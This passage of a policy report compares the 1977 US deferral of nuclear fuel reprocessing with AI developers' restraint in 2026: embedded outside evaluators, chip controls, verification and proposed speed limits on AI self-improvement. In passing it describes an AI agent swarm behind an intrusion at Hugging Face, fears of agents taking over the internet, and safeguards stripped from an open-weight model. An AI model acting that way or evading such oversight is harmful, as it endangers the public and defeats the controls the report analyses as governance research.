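A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They work on site within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company also set rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes.

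Neither company gave up a model or a sale by doing this, so neither left customers for the other to win. The step was as easy for a rival to copy as any an AI developer has taken. Britain and France stood to gain business from American restraint in 1977, but OpenAI had nothing to gain from being the only one of the two companies without outside evaluators.

The sequence alone does not prove that OpenAI imitated Anthropic. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already published investigations of the July intrusion at Hugging Face, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so OpenAI was dealing with METR before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's rules for four separate groups may also have taken more than a month to negotiate. METR could have proposed the idea to both companies, or both could have been responding to the same incidents and political pressure. An internal OpenAI document that gave Anthropic's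 decision as a reason would be much stronger evidence.

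## How far the conditions of 1977 hold for AI

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they rarely discuss the 1977 deferral. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They cover the first attempts to control the atomic bomb, later arms treaties, the IAEA and the regulation of power stations. The review describes no study of Carter's deferral, so the comparison with 1977 is this report's own inference from the nuclear cases.

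Hatz lists the usual objections to nuclear analogies. AI has uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon is one kind of device. Software is harder to monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. Some of these objections are weaker when AI is compared with the deferral instead of the bomb, because plutonium fuel was a commercial product, private companies owned Barnwell, and governments disagreed about how dangerous reprocessing was.

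Hatz argues that comparing two cases can be useful even where they differ, because the differences can show that a policy that worked once would fail now. But a single historical episode proves little, as some of the reviewed works acknowledge. Several countries responded to the deferral, but their responses are not independent evidence, because they all faced the same uranium market and the same American president.

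In the follower model, a follower copies the leader's restraint if persuasion and expected penalties (P + C) outweigh its own benefit and the vacated market (B + M). The conditions behind these terms have changed unevenly:

| Condition | Reprocessing after 1977 | AI in late 2026 | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the forgone design | Small, though governments expected more | Small for some designs, possibly enormous for others | Depends on the design |
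| Danger to the follower itself | Fell mostly on other countries | Could hit the developer first | Helps |
| Vacated market | Took years to fill | Customers can download a substitute | Hurts |
| Leader's leverage | Veto over supplied fuel | Control over chip exports | Hurts, unless access depends on safety |
| Visibility | Large plants that inspectors could visit | Visible data centres, hidden training methods | Hurts |
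| Pace | Decades | Months | Works both ways |

### What a follower would give up

Reprocessing turned out to be worth little as a source of cheap fuel, as Ford's advisers had suspected in 1976. AI as a whole is worth far more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. That figure is a seller's estimate of all the spending its products might compete for, so it is much larger than any revenue the company could expect.

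A developer that forgoes a dangerous AI design also loses less than the nuclear case suggests, because it can still sell a safer one and loses only the difference in value between the two. For training methods that keep a model's reasoning readable, that difference may be small, since DeepSeek gave up only a little performance when it did something similar. For recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with little human help, the difference could be enormous, because a company that managed it first might leave its competitors far behind. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging about narrow limits on training methods than about limits on self-improvement.

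Followers in AI have one reason for restraint that Britain and France lacked. Those countries already had nuclear weapons, and the main danger of their reprocessing was that other countries would get the bomb. But an AI developer that loses control of a model may be among the first victims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

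A rival that believed this forecast would expect less benefit from going ahead, whatever Anthropic did. The leader would then need to provide convincing evidence of the danger more than set a good example. But many people in power are unconvinced. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

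### Who takes the vacated market

Britain and France gained reprocessing customers after the American withdrawal, but had to build plants before they could serve most of them. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China suggests that rivals would replace American AI suppliers much faster if those suppliers withdrew. The committees' Republican chairmen found that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

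The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's official announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes the worry that companies must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

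This does not show that safety restraint created the opening, because American developers also keep their best models closed to make money by selling access. The report is better evidence that if a leader withdrew a product for safety reasons, many customers would find a substitute, and some would not care where it came from.

Less money is also involved than the adoption figures suggest. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, whereas foreign customers paid for most of THORP and UP3. The chairmen expect users to pay later. They cite new licences that make some large users negotiate separate agreements, and researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen have a policy to promote, since their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal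 contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

In the report's most troubling case, an American developer said in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Withholding the American model therefore kept this ability out of public hands for about five months.

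Restraint in AI may still slow followers in a way it did not in 1977. The committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models to imitate them. If so, a leader that withholds a model also denies its rivals outputs they could train on. Closing Barnwell did not hold back French engineers, who already knew how to reprocess fuel.

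Open weights also undermine any AI equivalent of the policy that did most to stop reprocessing from spreading, the French and West German refusal to sell more plants. A company that publishes a model's weights supplies everyone at once and cannot take them back, so one such company is enough to defeat the restraint of all the others.

### Chip controls and consent rights

The United States could stop Japan from reprocessing fuel that Japan had already bought. The closest equivalent to that power in AI is control over advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, because each process depends on equipment or material that is hard to make and can be withheld. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each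 of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier states regulate has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Chips are harder for border officials to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Sastry and colleagues also find no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium to build one, but a moderately skilled person can download a model and use it without the expense of training it.

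Anthropic strongly supports chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic partly credits export controls for the democracies' lead in computing power. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from the policy it recommends. Some technology also gets past the controls. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports allegations from a second House investigation that sophisticated networks smuggle advanced chip technology into China.

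Consent rights let Washington bargain for concessions in a way that an unconditional export ban, even a watertight one, would not. American officials could approve reprocessing in Japan in return for concessions such as postponing the plutonium conversion plant. If the United States refuses to sell chips to a Chinese developer no matter what it builds, the developer gains nothing by building more safely. In the follower model, C counts only penalties that a follower can avoid by holding back, so an unconditional ban adds nothing to C. A ban may still slow the developer down by denying it chips.

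*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the best chips. This would come closer to consent rights, but no such agency exists. The scheme could also backfire by pushing excluded countries to make their own chips, the kind of response the head of the IAEA feared in 1977. Sastry and colleagues note that chip controls already encourage other countries to develop a supply chain without American parts.

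Individual companies have much less leverage than the government. Anthropic cannot veto what OpenAI trains. It can refuse customers, and in September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from its services, wherever they operate. But this rule, like an unconditional chip ban, gives a Chinese developer nothing in return for restraint.

### How visible restraint is

Everyone could see that the Barnwell plant stood idle, but outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that a developer had given up a training method. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the technical innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end Nvidia chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

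Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a developer still needs a lot of computing power to confirm that a method is useful. Data centres with that much computing power are hard to hide. Outsiders could therefore check a promise not to do a very large training run more easily than a promise not to use a particular method within a permitted run.

Penalties deter less when it is hard to see what others are doing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an expected penalty just above 25 was enough to stop South Korea from reprocessing. If the chance of getting caught is only one in four, the threatened penalty has to be above 100 to have the same effect. It is also harder to persuade a rival, who may suspect that the leader is secretly using the method it claims to have given up.

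Outside evaluators can make hidden restraint easier to verify. Amodei calls them the key step for checking any promise to slow down. Scher cites the precedent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated review of a company's code, but some are not ready to use. The 28 methods would also work best on companies that had already agreed to inspection.

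### Months instead of decades

THORP took almost twenty years from its announcement to its first spent fuel, so waiting two years for INFCE would have made little difference to Britain. An AI leader has much less time to spare. If its closest follower is five months behind, as Zhipu was in hacking, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up 40 to 60% of the lead. That assumes the leader makes no progress while it waits, but it would probably keep working with its older models and lose less.

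Short development cycles also make restraint easier to copy. Parliament backed the THORP reprocessing plant in 1978, and Britain kept to that decision for forty years. AI developers choose their training methods again for each model, and they can use the same data centre to train a safer design or a more dangerous one. A rival could therefore copy the leader's restraint within months without writing off a plant, though it could also abandon that restraint just as quickly.

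Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. If he is right, a leader may have to act alone at first because legislation would come too late.

### Pacing by law

Amodei does not expect Anthropic's example to be enough. In September 2026 he proposed three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic committed itself to, was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law would prevent such an agreement. The third was for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for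 safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which addresses the problem of competitors taking the market that a developer gives up by slowing down alone.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible American law in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and set a pace for the most advanced models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

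Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei wants for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. The gap is a rough measure of how much less a leading company will do alone than it thinks necessary, although Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

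Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would run through six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

Sacks objects to the proposed law from the opposite position. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said that, as the leading developers, they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. He saw no need to suspend competition law so that they could "form a cartel", or to create an approval process that overrode product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. He later called the November plan regulatory capture,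 meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf, who favours regulation, also objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. The French had similar doubts about American motives in 1977. But a self-interested proposal can still be sound, and legislators could adopt a speed limit without letting Anthropic write it.

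A more serious problem with Sacks's alternative is that it relies on each company to hold back while its rivals are free to take its customers. Liability would help by raising the expected cost of a dangerous product. On 9 December, Europe will extend strict liability, which does not require victims to prove negligence, to standalone software. But courts act after the damage is done, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Courts would also have trouble collecting from a foreign developer whose model anyone can download for free.

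### Talks with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Before the US and Chinese governments met to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss their shared fear of losing control of AI and to begin talking about how to slow its development, though it did not expect a treaty. That month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it does not limit what either side builds.

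The nuclear literature suggests why a limit would be harder to agree on. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping the spread of weapons. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials could see that as another plan to preserve an American lead, much as West German and Japanese leaders complained of discrimination in 1977.

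The US and China would not need to trust each other to reach an agreement if each could check what the other was doing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, amodo argues that verification technology made nuclear agreements possible and could do the same for AI. Scher's findings suggest that an agreement should start with the largest training runs, because inspectors would have the best chance of detecting them.

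### Two readings of the nuclear record

On a pessimistic reading, restraint by example fails, and only agreements or leverage change what others do. Britain and France ignored the American example, while South Korea gave way to threats before there was any example to follow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that an AI pause needs clear rules, enforcement and verification, and that people will ignore rules without enforcement. Carter's policy had a rule for the allies but little enforcement outside Japan. This reading is stronger for AI because rivals can fill the market left by those who hold back faster than Britain and France did.

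On a more hopeful reading, an example can still influence undecided actors and make a later agreement more credible. Amodei describes one way this might work. He says that many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. But the mechanism is plausible, and nothing in the nuclear cases resembles it, since France did not lose engineers to American companies by continuing to reprocess.

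Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The United States did not face this dilemma in 1977, because it could set an example by leaving a plant idle.

It is less clear that acting first makes an agreement easier to reach. A government or company that already follows a rule can ask others to accept it without looking hypocritical. But Carter deferred reprocessing without asking for anything in return, so he could not offer the same concession later. Voluntary restraint can also help opponents of regulation argue that no law is needed. In September, Sacks was already telling the companies that they could slow down without a new one. Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it is short, leaving most of the proposed 60 to 90 days for a law to add.

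The pessimistic reading fits companies that are already racing to build the most capable models, as it fitted Britain and France. The hopeful reading is most convincing for developers still choosing between training methods, because they can change course easily and may protect themselves by doing so. It is less convincing as a way to keep a dangerous model from countries and groups that could not build one themselves, because they would need only one developer to publish the weights.
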